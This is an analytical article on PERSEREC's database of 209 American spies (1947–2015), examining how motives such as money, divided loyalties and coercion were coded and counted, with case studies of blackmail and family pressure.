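# Coercion, Foreign Ties and Divided Loyalty as Motives in Espionage Case Datasets

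## What are the espionage case datasets, and how do they record a motive?

An espionage case dataset is a list of known spies in which researchers have coded details of each person and crime, such as age, employer, citizenship, the country that received the secrets, the money paid, and the motive. Security officials use these datasets to decide what warning signs to watch for in the people they trust. The datasets also bear on the long-standing fear that a foreign government will force someone to spy by blackmail or by threatening a relative, and on how such coercion compares with more ordinary motives such as money or a grudge at work.

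The fullest public account of American espionage cases comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research office of the US Department of Defense. Its database covers 209 Americans who began espionage-related offenses between 1947 and 2015. Applying its figures to another workplace, such as a private AI company, requires knowing which people the database includes and how its coders assigned motives.

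### From the Walker case to 209 names

John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold code material to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades and recruited a friend, his brother and his son to help. His former wife told the FBI, and he was arrested in May 1985, a year in which eleven Americans were arrested for espionage. A commission led by Richard Stilwell, a retired general, then reviewed the Pentagon's security practices. According to *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), the commission found very little research to guide it and asked for more. PERSEREC opened in 1986, and the spy database was one of its first projects.

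The center's main concern is the security clearance, the government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) describes the process. Investigators look into the applicant's background, and officials called adjudicators weigh the findings against 13 guidelines covering matters such as debt, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct. Four of these (allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities) bear on possible loyalty to another country. Applicants who pass sign a nondisclosure agreement and get access up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level, with a further category for especially sensitive intelligence. They face further checks for as long as they keep that access.

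Of the 173 people in the database in 2008, 126 held a security clearance when they began spying or had held one earlier. The others stole papers, relied on a friend or spouse with access, or passed material that was sensitive but unclassified.

Herbig and Wiskoff reviewed five earlier or parallel studies of spies. Three date from 1988: a Defense Intelligence Agency study of 54 cases, an Air Force study of 23 and a Sandia study of 111. The fourth is a 1997 article by Stan Taylor and Daniel Snow on 139 cases. In the fifth, Project Slammer, interviewers questioned convicted spies in prison and gave them psychological tests. Herbig and Wiskoff report that the interviewers asked different prisoners different questions and never defined their terms rigorously, and the project stopped.

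PERSEREC has published four public reports. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, began with more than 150 candidates and kept 117. The 2002 report covered 150 people, the 2008 report covered 173, and Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covered 209. No later public edition is known. When the website Small Wars Journal reposted Herbig's report in September 2025, it was still the 2017 text. The public series therefore does not cover anyone who began spying after 2015.

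The growth from 117 to 209 doesn't count new arrests alone, because some of the later additions are old cases that surfaced late. The scope also changed in 2002, when the start date moved from 1945 to 1947 and spies who had begun before or during the Second World War went into a separate database. This removed the atomic spies around Julius Rosenberg. The database is closed to the public, but outsiders can read the reports, which list names and a few traits for each spy.

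### Who gets onto the list

A person must be a US citizen, by birth or naturalization, and must fit one of five rules:

1. The person has a conviction for espionage, or for conspiring or attempting to commit it, or admitted intending to.
2. Prosecutors brought an espionage case, but the person committed suicide before the trial or sentencing was over.
3. Clear evidence of espionage exists, but there was no prosecution. The person defected, died early in the investigation, or got immunity, an exchange, a discharge or a quiet retirement.
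4. Clear evidence exists and the first charges were espionage-related, but a plea bargain brought them down to something lesser, such as mishandling classified papers.
5. The charge was acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign power, and there is evidence that the person collected information and passed it or meant to.

The fifth rule dates from 2008. Herbig and Wiskoff counted 114, 4, 14 and 18 of their 150 people under the first four rules, respectively. About one in eight never went through a complete prosecution, and about as many were prosecuted for an offense other than espionage. Including these people is sensible, since a list of convictions alone would leave out defectors and people the government preferred not to try. It also means that no court ever tested the facts in some cases.

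Herbig's list excludes people caught with classified papers at home unless there is evidence that they intended to pass them on. It also excludes foreigners, however deeply they were involved. Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese intelligence officer with permanent residence in the United States, went to prison for carrying documents to Beijing for a spy ring. Herbig describes her case but does not count her because she was not a U.S. citizen.

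Since 2008 the reports have sorted people into three cohorts by the year they began spying, not the year of their arrest. In the 2017 edition, 68 people began between 1947 and 1979, 74 between 1980 and 1989, and 67 between 1990 and 2015. Herbig divides them this way on the grounds that the circumstances of the time shape a decision to spy, and that the end of the Cold War changed those circumstances. The 1980s form a separate cohort because so many young servicemen tried and failed to sell secrets in that decade. Most of the growth between the 2008 and 2017 editions was in the last cohort, which gained 30 people, while the first gained two and the second four.

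The 2017 report also divides the offenses into five types:

- Classic espionage is the passing of controlled national security information, usually classified, to a foreign government.
- Leaks are secrets given to the press or the public.
- Acting as an agent of a foreign government is a separate crime, and an easier one to prove, because the espionage laws demand stricter evidence of what the accused knew and intended.
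- Export control violations come under the laws that restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad.
- Economic espionage is the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, a federal crime since 1996.

One person can fall under several types. None of the five rules specifically covers leakers, exporters or thieves of trade secrets. They fall under the looser heading of "espionage-related" offenses, which Herbig defines as crimes under neighboring laws that are identical to espionage in important respects. Classic espionage accounts for 94% of the first cohort, 95% of the second and 78% of the third. Comparing motives across the cohorts therefore partly means comparing somewhat different crimes, and Herbig lists the broader range of offenses among the reasons divided loyalties became more common after 1990.

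### How a case file becomes a motive

PERSEREC's staff collect newspaper and magazine stories, biographies, scholarly articles, other researchers' case histories and, where they can get them, court documents and published interviews. They have also searched federal agencies' classified files for missing facts, though most of what they store is unclassified. A coder then fills in a form using a codebook. The 1992 version had 56 entries, from place of birth to length of sentence. Several people have done the coding over the years. Most entries that can change over time, such as marital status, describe the person when the spying began.

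Motive is one of these entries and by far the hardest to code. The coder records a single motive as the sole motive or, if there are several, marks one as primary and the others as secondary or tertiary. By 2008 coders could also mark a "continuing" motive, one that was absent at the start but kept the person spying. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, for example, seems to have begun working for the Chinese Communists as an idealistic student in the 1940s, but he later spied from inside the CIA and put the proceeds into real estate.

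Herbig acknowledges that the ranking is a subjective judgment based on written sources, without interviews. Coders prefer evidence from the time of the crime to what a spy says after capture, when people tend to remember their intentions as better than they were. For some spies, the only evidence of motive is what they said after capture.

Herbig ranks several motives for each of two men in one spy ring. Tai Shen Kuo, a Taiwanese-born businessman in New Orleans, gathered Pentagon information for a handler in China. Herbig lists his motives as money first, then divided loyalties toward China, then thrills. For Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who sold Kuo documents, Herbig also lists money first, followed by a wish to please a generous friend and the career boost he expected from a partnership Kuo had used to entice him.

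The published tables present these codes in two ways that are easy to mix up. One counts people by their strong motive, meaning the sole or primary one. The other counts every motive at any rank, so Kuo appears three times and the percentages are shares of all motives, not of all people.

### The seven motives

- Money covers need as well as greed. Where the sources allowed it, coders noted which of the two it was.
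- Divided loyalties means a commitment to another country or cause that the offender put before the United States. The cause can be communism or a terrorist group as well as a nation.
- Disgruntlement means feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually over treatment at work. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, later told a reporter that he had wanted to hurt the Bureau.
- Ingratiation means spying to please or help someone: a relative, a lover, a friend, a handler.
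- Coercion means being forced to spy, by blackmail or by threats to oneself or others.
- Thrills covers the pleasure of danger, of acting out a spy novel, or of beating the system. Christopher Cooke, an Air Force lieutenant, pestered the Soviet embassy for almost a year in the hope of secret drop sites and the codename "Scorpion".
- Recognition or ego means spying to gain status, advancement or appreciation. In recent cases it often looks like ordinary career ambition.

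There is no code for family pressure. A threat against a relative should go under coercion and a relative's plea for help under ingratiation, but real cases can fall between the two. Ronald Humphrey, an employee of the US Information Agency, gave State Department documents to a Vietnamese friend, who sent them to Hanoi's delegation at the Paris peace talks. He hoped Vietnam would let his common-law wife and her four children leave. Herbig and Wiskoff class this as ingratiation. A stricter reader could call it pressure, since the government he was trying to please controlled whether his family could leave.

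The list has also changed since 1992, when Wood and Wiskoff used six motives. One was "ideology", which referred to a rival political or economic system such as communism. Herbig and Wiskoff widened it to "divided loyalties" in 2002 because more of the newer cases involved a national or ethnic attachment. Coders may already have been applying "ideology" more broadly in 1992, since that year's report lists Thomas Dolce as an "ideological" spy. Dolce was an Army research analyst who gave documents to South Africa, a country he was fond of and had once moved to. The wider code groups together a convinced communist, a supporter of Al Qaeda and a man who wants to help his parents' homeland, and nobody can separate them using the published totals.

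The codes for vanity also changed. The 1992 list had a single code for "thrills/self-importance". In 2002 this was split into thrills, which still included the ego-boost of outwitting one's colleagues, and recognition, which covered the wish for approval. By 2008 the second code was labelled "recognition or ego". Because of these changes, figures for "ego" may not be comparable across reports.

A shorter and well-known list is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace the acronym's first appearance in print to the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. They object that the list came from conventional wisdom rather than research, and that its categories are so broad that almost any case can be made to fit. The problem is worst with ego, since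 money and ideology can both be ways of feeding it. On their reading, PERSEREC kept money, ideology and coercion, and split ego into disgruntlement, ingratiation and thrills. The split helps with grudges and vanity, but the two lists are much alike on coercion, and neither has a separate category for family.

### A foreign tie is not a motive

The database records a person's links abroad separately from their reasons for spying. These links are circumstances that millions of people who never spy share. The 2017 report has three entries for them. The first is foreign relatives. The second, foreign connections, covers business or professional relationships and acquaintances. The third, foreign cultural ties, covers speaking the language of one's country of origin at home, belonging to groups focused on that country, or taking part in political or educational activities there.

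A spy can have foreign ties without being motivated by divided loyalties, or the reverse. Kuo had business contacts all over China, but his primary motive was money. Frederick Hamilton, a Defense Intelligence Agency technician in Peru, gave secret reports to Ecuador because he believed this would prevent a war between Peru and Ecuador. In 2008 Herbig used him to show that divided loyalties do not require foreign birth, relatives or business abroad. In 2017 he appears among the examples of ingratiation. He may well be coded for both motives, but his case shows how hard it can be to tell two motives apart.

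Coders recorded a spy as having foreign relatives only when a source explicitly said so, and the published table combines "no or unknown" in a single row. That row therefore includes both spies who had no family overseas and those whose overseas relatives were never mentioned in the sources.

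## How often did coercion, loyalty, money and ego drive American spies?

Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 Americans in PERSEREC's database, divided loyalties for 52, coercion for five, and a wish for recognition for two. All five whose main motive was coercion began spying before 1980. These totals combine the three cohorts in Herbig's 2017 report. The coercion figure has stayed the same through fifteen years of updates, but the order of money and loyalty among recent spies reversed between the last two editions, and coding one case differently would reverse it again.

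### The main motive

Each person has exactly one strong motive, so each column below adds up to the number of people in it.

| Strong motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) | All 209 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (64%) | 25 (37%) | 102 (49%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (36%) | 52 (25%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (18%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) | 27 (13%) |
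| Ingratiation | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) | 19 (9%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 | 5 (2%) |
| Thrills | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 0 | 2 (1%) |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

Money was most common as a motive among people who began spying in the 1980s, and became less common after that. Much of this rise and fall probably reflects who was trying to spy. In Herbig and Wiskoff's 2002 study of 150 people, money was a motive for 59 of the 73 service members and 45 of the 77 civilians, while divided loyalties motivated only six of the service members but 27 of the civilians. Many of those who began in the 1980s were young servicemen, whereas three-quarters of those who began after 1990 were civilians. One would therefore expect money to become less common as a motive, and divided loyalties more common, even if motives within each group stayed the same.

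The authorities stopped 39 of the 150 people before they passed any information, mostly in the 1980s. Of those 39, 34 wanted money, compared with 70 of the 111 who delivered information. Money was still the most common motive among the 111, but part of its overall lead comes from would-be sellers who were caught on their first attempt.

The money code covers different situations. Of the 84 people for whom money was the strong motive in the 2002 edition, Herbig and Wiskoff had details on 64, of whom about half were in debt and about a fifth were greedy. Another 17 people admitted that they had started for some other reason and continued for the money. The code also records what people wanted, and they often didn't get it. In the 2017 edition, 68% of the most recent cohort received no payment.

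### Percentages of motives and percentages of people

Herbig counts 363 motives, at every rank, for the 209 people, and her percentages are shares of those motives. According to the summary of the 2017 edition, money "was a motive for 28%" in the recent cohort. This is easy to misread as 28% of the spies, but it means 37 of 134 motives. Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 spies, or 55%.

Her chapter on divided loyalties confirms the people-based reading. She counts 30 people in the recent cohort with that motive and gives their share as 45%, but the table of all motives lists the same 30 as 22%.

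The next table shows the share of people who had each motive, at any strength. The last column has the percentages Herbig printed for the recent cohort.

| Motive at any strength | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) | All 209 | Share of the 134 motives, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) | 136 (65%) | 28% |
| Divided loyalties | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) | 65 (31%) | 22% |
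| Disgruntlement | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) | 59 (28%) | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 6 (9%) | 12 (16%) | 22 (33%) | 40 (19%) | 16% |
| Recognition or ego | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (27%) | 27 (13%) | 13% |
| Thrills | 10 (15%) | 10 (14%) | 5 (7%) | 25 (12%) | 4% |
| Coercion | 7 (10%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) | 11 (5%) | 2% |

Counting motives as a share of all motives rather than of people affects the trends as well as the levels. Coders recorded an average of about 1.5 motives per person in the first cohort, 1.7 in the second and exactly 2.0 in the third. As that average rises, each motive's share of the total shrinks, even if the same proportion of people hold it. In the printed figures, which are shares of motives, money falls from 41% in the first cohort to 28% in the third, but as a share of people it falls only from 60% to 55%. Its fall from the 1980s peak is large on either count. The printed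 figures also understate the growth of other motives. Loyalty rises from 17% to 22% of motives but from 25% to 45% of people, and ingratiation rises from 6% to 16% of motives but from 9% to 33% of people.

The average may have gone up because recent spies have more mixed motives, or because coders had fuller accounts of recent cases and recorded more motives. The published totals fit both explanations.

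### Coercion

Counting motives of any strength raises the number of coerced spies from five to eleven. Two of the eleven belong to the recent cohort, and in both cases coders ranked coercion below another motive.

Coercion has remained a rare motive as the database has grown. In 2002, Herbig and Wiskoff counted five people with coercion as a strong motive, and eight with it as a motive of any strength. Herbig again counted five people with it as a strong motive in 2008, and that number was still five in 2017, when the list was 59 people longer.

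A separate entry in the database gives weak support. Coders noted any event that seemed to have set off the spying, and Herbig reports "facing a threat to self or family" for two of the 209. Coders recorded an immediate financial crisis for 16 and a conflict with another person or at work also for 16. Much of this information is missing from the sources, and the label does not specify who made the threat.

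The 5% figure for all spies may be misleading, however, because most people in the database volunteered, so no foreign service had to force them. Herbig and Wiskoff split their cases by how the spying began. Coercion was not a motive for any of the 94 volunteers. It was a motive for seven of the 32 people whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited, and the only motive for four of those seven. Money was a motive for 21 of the same 32, and divided loyalties for ten. So in this mostly Cold War group, coercion played a part in more than a fifth of recruitments by foreign intelligence services.

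All five people with coercion as a strong motive are in the first cohort. If the five had been scattered at random among the 209, the probability of all of them landing among the first 68 would be about 0.3%, so chance is a poor explanation. Herbig points to the fall of the Iron Curtain, which freed people in Eastern Europe whom Communist services had used as hostages against relatives in the West, and to growing acceptance of homosexuality, which weakened threats to expose it. She adds that terrorist groups could conceivably introduce new forms of coercion by threatening violence.

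Both changes could plausibly explain the low numbers since 1990, but they fit the 1980s less well. The Berlin Wall stood until November 1989, yet there were no cases of strong coercion among the 74 people who began spying in the 1980s. The last of the five began in 1978.

The 1980s may have no cases with coercion as the strong motive only because volunteers had become so numerous that foreign services had little recruiting to do. The services recruited only ten of the 70 people whom Herbig listed for that decade in 2008, against 24 in the earlier cohort. Coercion was the strong motive for four or five of those 24. At that rate, the chance of finding no such case among ten recruits is between one in ten and one in six.

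### Ego and the wish to please

Ego looks negligible in the first table but substantial in the second. Recognition was a strong motive for two people and a motive of some strength for 27. Thrills, which overlap with ego, were a strong motive for two and a motive of some strength for 25. In the recent cohort, 18 of 67 people wanted recognition, but it was the main motive for only one of them. The counts for recognition and thrills can't be added, because one person may have had both motives. Between 18 and 23 of the 67 had at least one of them, compared with two who had coercion as a motive.

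Michael Peri is a typical case of ego as a contributing motive. He was a 22-year-old Army electronic warfare specialist in West Germany who fled to the East with military secrets in 1989 and came back after a week. He said he felt overworked and underappreciated. Herbig and Wiskoff list recognition as one of his motives, but not the primary one.

The rise from two people to seven to 18 calls for some caution because the recognition code has changed. In 2002 Herbig and Wiskoff found recognition in only six of 150 people. Herbig now uses the code to include career ambition and the pleasure of playing expert adviser to someone important, which are both common enough that a coder who looks for them will often find them.

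Some spies driven by ego are surely counted under money. Herbig cites the psychiatrist Charney, who interviewed the spies Earl Pitts, Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan. All three had wanted money, but Charney concluded that their underlying motive was an intolerable sense of failure. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, ostensibly needed $50,000 to pay his debts. He later told an interviewer that the money mattered because it showed he "was not a failure". Classifying Ames under money isn't wrong, but a table built this way will tend to understate ego.

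Ingratiation follows a similar pattern. It was the strong motive of seven people in the recent cohort and a motive of some strength for 22. Family pressure that falls short of a threat would appear under this code, but the totals do not separate relatives from friends, lovers and handlers. Herbig's examples include wives and girlfriends who helped their partners, a son who helped his imprisoned father, a CIA officer who enjoyed being a source for journalists, and two servicemen, Ryan Anderson and Hassan Abujihaad, who wanted to help Al Qaeda. Another coder might well have put the two servicemen under divided loyalties, perhaps with better reason. A handful of such decisions would visibly change both counts.

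### Money or loyalty since 1990?

For most of the time PERSEREC has published on post-Cold War spies, divided loyalties were the most common motive. Herbig and Wiskoff counted 33 motives among people who began spying in the 1990s, of which 31% were divided loyalties, 21% money and 21% ingratiation. Herbig's 2008 figures also put that motive well ahead, but in 2017 divided loyalties trailed the leading motive by one person.

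| Edition | People who began since 1990 | Money: sole + primary | Divided loyalties: sole + primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 37 | 1 + 9 = 10 (27%) | 8 + 9 = 17 (46%) |
| 2017 | 67 | 7 + 18 = 25 (37%) | 9 + 15 = 24 (36%) |

The denominator is also easy to mistake in the 2008 edition. Its summary says that 57% of the Americans who began spying since 1990 were motivated solely by divided loyalties, but that is eight of the 14 people who had a single motive. The eight are 22% of all 37 people in the cohort. Comparing the 57% with the 2017 figures for sole motives (nine of 67, or 13%) would wrongly suggest a collapse.

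Thirty people joined the cohort, and the two published lists of names show that nobody left. The count for money rose by 15, loyalty by seven, disgruntlement by four, ingratiation by three and recognition by one. These are net changes, because the coders also revised some older files. The number of people with disgruntlement as their only motive fell from three to two although nobody left the cohort, so at least one earlier judgement must have changed.

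Money's lead over loyalty in 2017, 25 to 24, depends on very few cases. Three of the 30 newcomers, Tai Shen Kuo and his Pentagon sources Gregg Bergersen and James Fondren, belong to one ring. Money was the main motive of all three, though Herbig is a little hesitant about Fondren. Without them, loyalty would lead by 24 to 22. Loyalty would also lead, by 25 to 24, if a coder had ranked Kuo's loyalty to China above his wish for money. The order also depends on which motives one counts. Loyalty still leads by nine to seven among people with a single motive, while money leads by 37 to 30 when motives of any strength count.

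The gap between money and loyalty in 2008 could also be due to chance. If each of the 27 people with one or the other as a strong motive had been equally likely to have either, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about one time in four. If we treat the 67 people in the 2017 cohort as a random sample, the range for each motive is roughly 25% to 49%. At most, the figures support the claim that the two motives were about level.

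The broader range of offenses also complicates the comparison. Of the 67 people, 11 fall only under acting as a foreign agent and four only under export control violations, while seven combined classic espionage with leaks. The foreign agents may well have added to loyalty's growth, as Herbig supposes, since some of them worked for governments they favored. Export cases usually involve a sale, so they should favor money as a motive. Loyalty lost its lead in the edition that added five of the seven leakers. Herbig does not publish motives by type of offense, and her list of names has no motive column, so outsiders cannot tell how the wider scope affected the ranking.

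Despite the broader scope, only one of the 209 people is coded for economic espionage, and that person is in the first cohort. The motive counts therefore contain almost nothing about people who steal trade secrets for a foreign government.

Loyalty may yet move ahead again as more cases come to light. Between its 2008 and 2017 editions, the database gained six people who had begun spying between 1979 and 1987. In the two older cohorts, the count for divided loyalties as a strong motive rose by six, while the counts for all other strong motives stayed the same. Unless coders made revisions that happened to cancel out, all six had spied mainly out of loyalty. One was Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an Army arsenal who gave documents to Israel from 1979 to 1985. The FBI arrested him in 2008. Two others, Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, spied for Cuba for three decades and took no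 money.

Six people are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because someone who spies from conviction and takes no payment has no unexplained spending for colleagues to notice. If such spies generally take longer to discover, the recent cohort is still missing some of them, and later additions will raise the count for loyalty more than the counts for other motives.

Divided loyalties became a more common motive after the 1980s. All three editions show this increase, though they used different sets of cases, so it is better supported than the ranking of motives. Divided loyalties were a strong motive for 18% of the people who began spying in the 1980s and 36% of those who began later. When motives of any strength are counted, the share rose from 24% to 45%.

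### What a zero can rule out

None of the 67 people in the recent cohort had coercion as a strong motive. A rare motive can easily be missing from a group this small, so the true rate could still be above zero.

The usual way to express this is to ask how common coercion could be and still leave no trace. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all spies act mainly under coercion, and that the 67 are a random sample of all spies. The chance that none of them is a coerced spy is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 67 times, or (1 − *p*)^67. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

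*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/67) ≈ 0.044.

If the true share were above 4.4%, a sample of this size would contain at least one such spy more than 95% of the time. The data are therefore compatible, at that level of confidence, with any share from zero to about one in 23. Dividing three by the number of people gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, 4.5%.

The upper limit depends on the group chosen. Adding the 1980s cohort gives zero strong cases in 141 and lowers the limit to 2.1%. Counting coercion of any strength since 1990 gives two cases in 67 and raises it to 9.1%. The limit is highest for people recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Herbig's percentages imply about 16 of them in the recent cohort, and zero strong cases in 16 is compatible with a true share of up to 17%, not far below the rate among such recruits before 1980.

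All these limits assume random sampling, but the database is not a random sample. Herbig and Wiskoff describe it as the publicly known part of a larger universe of espionage. They say it is impossible to know how many spies are in classified files, escaped prosecution or have never been discovered. Kuo's ring also supplies three members of the recent cohort and a Cuban ring in Florida at least four more, so the 67 people represent fewer than 67 independent cases. Herbig limits her analysis to comparing frequencies because the numbers are too small for more sophisticated methods.

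The 4.4% accounts only for chance variation. The true share could be higher than 4.4% if coerced spies are harder to detect than people who sell secrets, or if their files do not mention the threat, and the table would not show either problem.

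## What happened in the cases that involved coercion or family pressure?

Herbig and Wiskoff give the most detailed public account of coerced spies, counting eight among their 150 people in 2002. Four were blackmailed. In a fifth case the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, threatened Svetlana Tumanova's relatives. Herbig and Wiskoff do not explain how the other three were coerced. Coercion was the strong motive for five of the eight, probably Tumanova and the four blackmail victims, though Herbig and Wiskoff confirm this only for Tumanova.

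The study dates most of the cases to the 1950s and 1960s and the latest to 1978. But its charts of motives by decade include one instance of coercion in the 1980s and another in the 1990s, so the 1978 date presumably applies only to the five strong cases. By 2017, each of Herbig's three cohorts had gained one more case.

The four people in the two later cohorts can't be identified, because Herbig's list of names gives no motives. One can say only that someone recruited the two who were already in the 2002 edition, since none of the volunteers in that edition had coercion as a motive. The total of eight is also slightly uncertain, because two other tables in the same edition add up to nine.

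### Tumanova and Scarbeck

Tumanova was a civilian who began spying for the Soviet Union in 1978. According to the US Army, the KGB coerced her in West Germany by threatening her family in the Soviet Union. Coders recorded coercion as her only motive. She worked alone, while the ten other women in the database in 2002 were all accomplices or partners of men. She was arrested in September 1987.

Herbig and Wiskoff do not say which relatives the KGB threatened, what it threatened to do to them, or what Tumanova handed over. The claim that she was coerced is more credible coming from the Army than from a defendant, who has an obvious reason to say that someone forced her. The Army was the injured party and had little reason to excuse her. But it may have learned of the threat from Tumanova herself, in which case its account is weaker evidence than it seems.

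A foreign intelligence service arranged for Irvin Scarbeck to meet a woman, photographed him, and used the affair to blackmail him. He began passing information to Poland in December 1960, without payment, and was arrested less than six months later, in June 1961.

Herbig and Wiskoff sort the unpaid spies by motive and, oddly, put Scarbeck in a group of five who spied to help relatives or friends. They don't say whom he was helping. Besides fearing exposure, he may also have wanted to protect someone, which would make even this apparently simple case of blackmail hard to classify.

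The two kinds of threat also differ in how a victim can escape them. Someone in Scarbeck's position can confess to his employer. He may lose his job or his marriage, but the blackmailer then has much less to threaten him with. Confessing would not have protected Tumanova's family, who would still have been within the KGB's reach. In principle, a threat against relatives can last as long as the relatives stay where they are.

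### Where coercion gives way to ingratiation

Clayton Lonetree's case began much like Scarbeck's. He was a Marine guard in Moscow, and the KGB recruited him in 1986 through his Soviet girlfriend. Herbig and Wiskoff mention no threat and class his motive as ingratiation.

Donald Keyser, a senior State Department official, is harder to classify. In her 2008 report, Herbig describes his secret relationship with Isabelle Cheng, a Taiwanese intelligence officer. He hid a trip to Taipei from his superiors and offered Cheng information, telling her "All you need to do is ask". Exposure could have ended his career, which gave Taiwan the means to blackmail him. Keyser admitted that he could have been blackmailed but said that nobody had done it. Herbig uses him as an example of someone who spied primarily from ingratiation. Coders evidently count a case as coercion only if there is a sign that someone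 made a threat, even when the means to make one existed.

This rule works fairly well for love affairs but less well for families. In their 2002 report, Herbig and Wiskoff describe Ronald Humphrey, a US Information Agency employee whose common-law wife and her four children were trapped in Vietnam, in three different ways. They class his attempt to get the family released as ingratiation, but in their discussion of payment they say he sold documents for information about his wife. Elsewhere they cite him as an example of a foreign tie that "provided a hook for coercion", though they say there that the Soviets gained the advantage.

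Their bibliography lists a *Washington Post* story from February 1978, three days after Humphrey's arrest, headlined "Accused man's spouse says Vietnam holds son hostage". Herbig lists Humphrey as a volunteer, but if his spouse was right, he could have volunteered for the son's sake. Hanoi may never have needed to threaten him or ask him for anything. Humphrey was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

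Janos Szmolka's case falls between Humphrey's and Tumanova's but ended differently. Hungarian intelligence offered to make life easier for his mother, who lived in Hungary. Herbig and Wiskoff reasonably call this "implied blackmail", since the government could also make her life harder. Szmolka became a double agent for the FBI against Otto Gilbert, a spy for Hungary who was arrested in April 1982. Szmolka is not in the database because he never spied against the United States.

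In other cases a relative asked for help. Harold Nicholson was in prison for spying for Moscow when his son Nathaniel began to help him. Nathaniel's offense also involved Russia and lasted from 2006 until his arrest in January 2009. Herbig codes Nathaniel as a recruit and uses him to illustrate ingratiation. Her account doesn't suggest that Russia threatened either man or that Harold would have suffered if Nathaniel had refused, but a request from a parent in prison is still hard to turn down.

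Sometimes the Soviets approached a target through a relative who was working for them, without holding anyone hostage. George Trofimoff spied for decades for the stepbrother he had grown up with, a Russian Orthodox archbishop who was also a KGB agent. Sahag Dedeyan spied for a cousin whom the KGB had recruited.

The table sorts five of these cases by the kind of pressure.

| Kind of pressure | Person | What happened | PERSEREC's code | Family pressure? |
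|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against relatives | Tumanova | The KGB threatened her family in the Soviet Union | Coercion | Yes |
| Hostage-like leverage | Humphrey | Hanoi controlled whether his family could leave | Ingratiation | Yes |
| Request from a relative | Nathaniel Nicholson | He helped his imprisoned father | Ingratiation | Only in the broad sense |
| Affection | Lonetree | The KGB recruited him through his girlfriend | Ingratiation | No |
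| Threat of exposure | Scarbeck | A foreign service photographed and blackmailed him | Coercion | No |

Most readers would probably say that both Tumanova's and Humphrey's cases involved family pressure, but only Tumanova's counts as coercion. The coercion figures are therefore a poor measure of pressure through relatives, since they leave out Humphrey and include Scarbeck.

The 2008 edition allows a rough count under the broad definition. Among the 66 recruits whose recruiter was known, Herbig counted 42 recruited by a foreign intelligence service, 18 by a friend, and six by a relative. Adding Tumanova and Humphrey to those six gives eight of the 173 people, or just under 5%. This figure could be too high, because some of the six may have joined willingly for the good money the relative offered. It could also be too low, because other people may have acted for the sake of a relative without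 the published tables showing it.

When the recruiter was someone close, money and affection were often both motives. The 2002 edition covers 22 people recruited by relatives or friends. Money was a motive for 15 of them and ingratiation for 12. Coercion was a motive for only one, who also had other motives. John Walker's ring is the best-known example of such recruitment. Walker feared that retiring from the Navy would end his access to secrets, and he chose his friend, brother and son because they had access of their own.

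Seven of the 11 women in Herbig and Wiskoff's database had come to espionage through a husband, a lover or a friend, and Herbig and Wiskoff see "pressure by or a desire to please persons close to them" as a significant pattern among the women. One of the seven was Ruby Schuler, a secretary at a defense contractor in California who was recently divorced and an alcoholic. James Harper promised to look after her if she let him into her boss's office to copy documents. He also promised to marry her, so that neither would have to testify against the other. When she went on sick leave and lost access to the safe, he began seeing someone else, and she drank herself to death three months before his arrest. Harper exploited her badly, but there is no threat in the account. A coder who counted emotional dependence as coercion would find a good deal more coercion in the database than PERSEREC did.

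The charts of motives by decade cover only a person's reasons for first deciding to spy. If someone began for money, tried to stop, and continued because his handler threatened to expose him, the charts would show money and no coercion.

### Recruits and volunteers

Herbig and Wiskoff report that loyalty and coercion were "somewhat more likely" motives among people whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited. The numbers behind this are small:

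| Motive, at any strength | Recruited by a foreign service (32 people) | Volunteers (94 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Divided loyalties | 10 (31%) | 18 (19%) |
| Coercion | 7 (22%) | 0 |

If loyalty were equally common in both groups, a gap as large as the one in the table would still occur by chance roughly one time in five. The gap in coercion is far too large to be chance, but it follows almost by definition, since someone forced to spy by a foreign service has not volunteered. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that foreign services prefer people with divided loyalties, and almost no evidence about how often they try coercion.

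Of the 32 recruits, 30 worked for the Soviet Union or for its Eastern European and Cuban allies. The exceptions were Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who spied for China, and Joseph Brown, who passed information to a Philippine official.

Even these services usually had other ways to persuade people. Nelson Drummond was a Navy clerk in London in 1958 when a Soviet agent struck up a conversation with him in the street. The agent already knew that Drummond was chronically in debt and offered him £250. Drummond went on to spy for about five years. Herbig and Wiskoff describe an offer of money and no threat, though a stranger who knows that much about one's debts may be frightening.

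### Why did coercion become rarer?

Herbig attributes the decline to the opening of Eastern Europe and the wider acceptance of homosexuality. Both explanations are sensible, but the cases support them less than one might expect.

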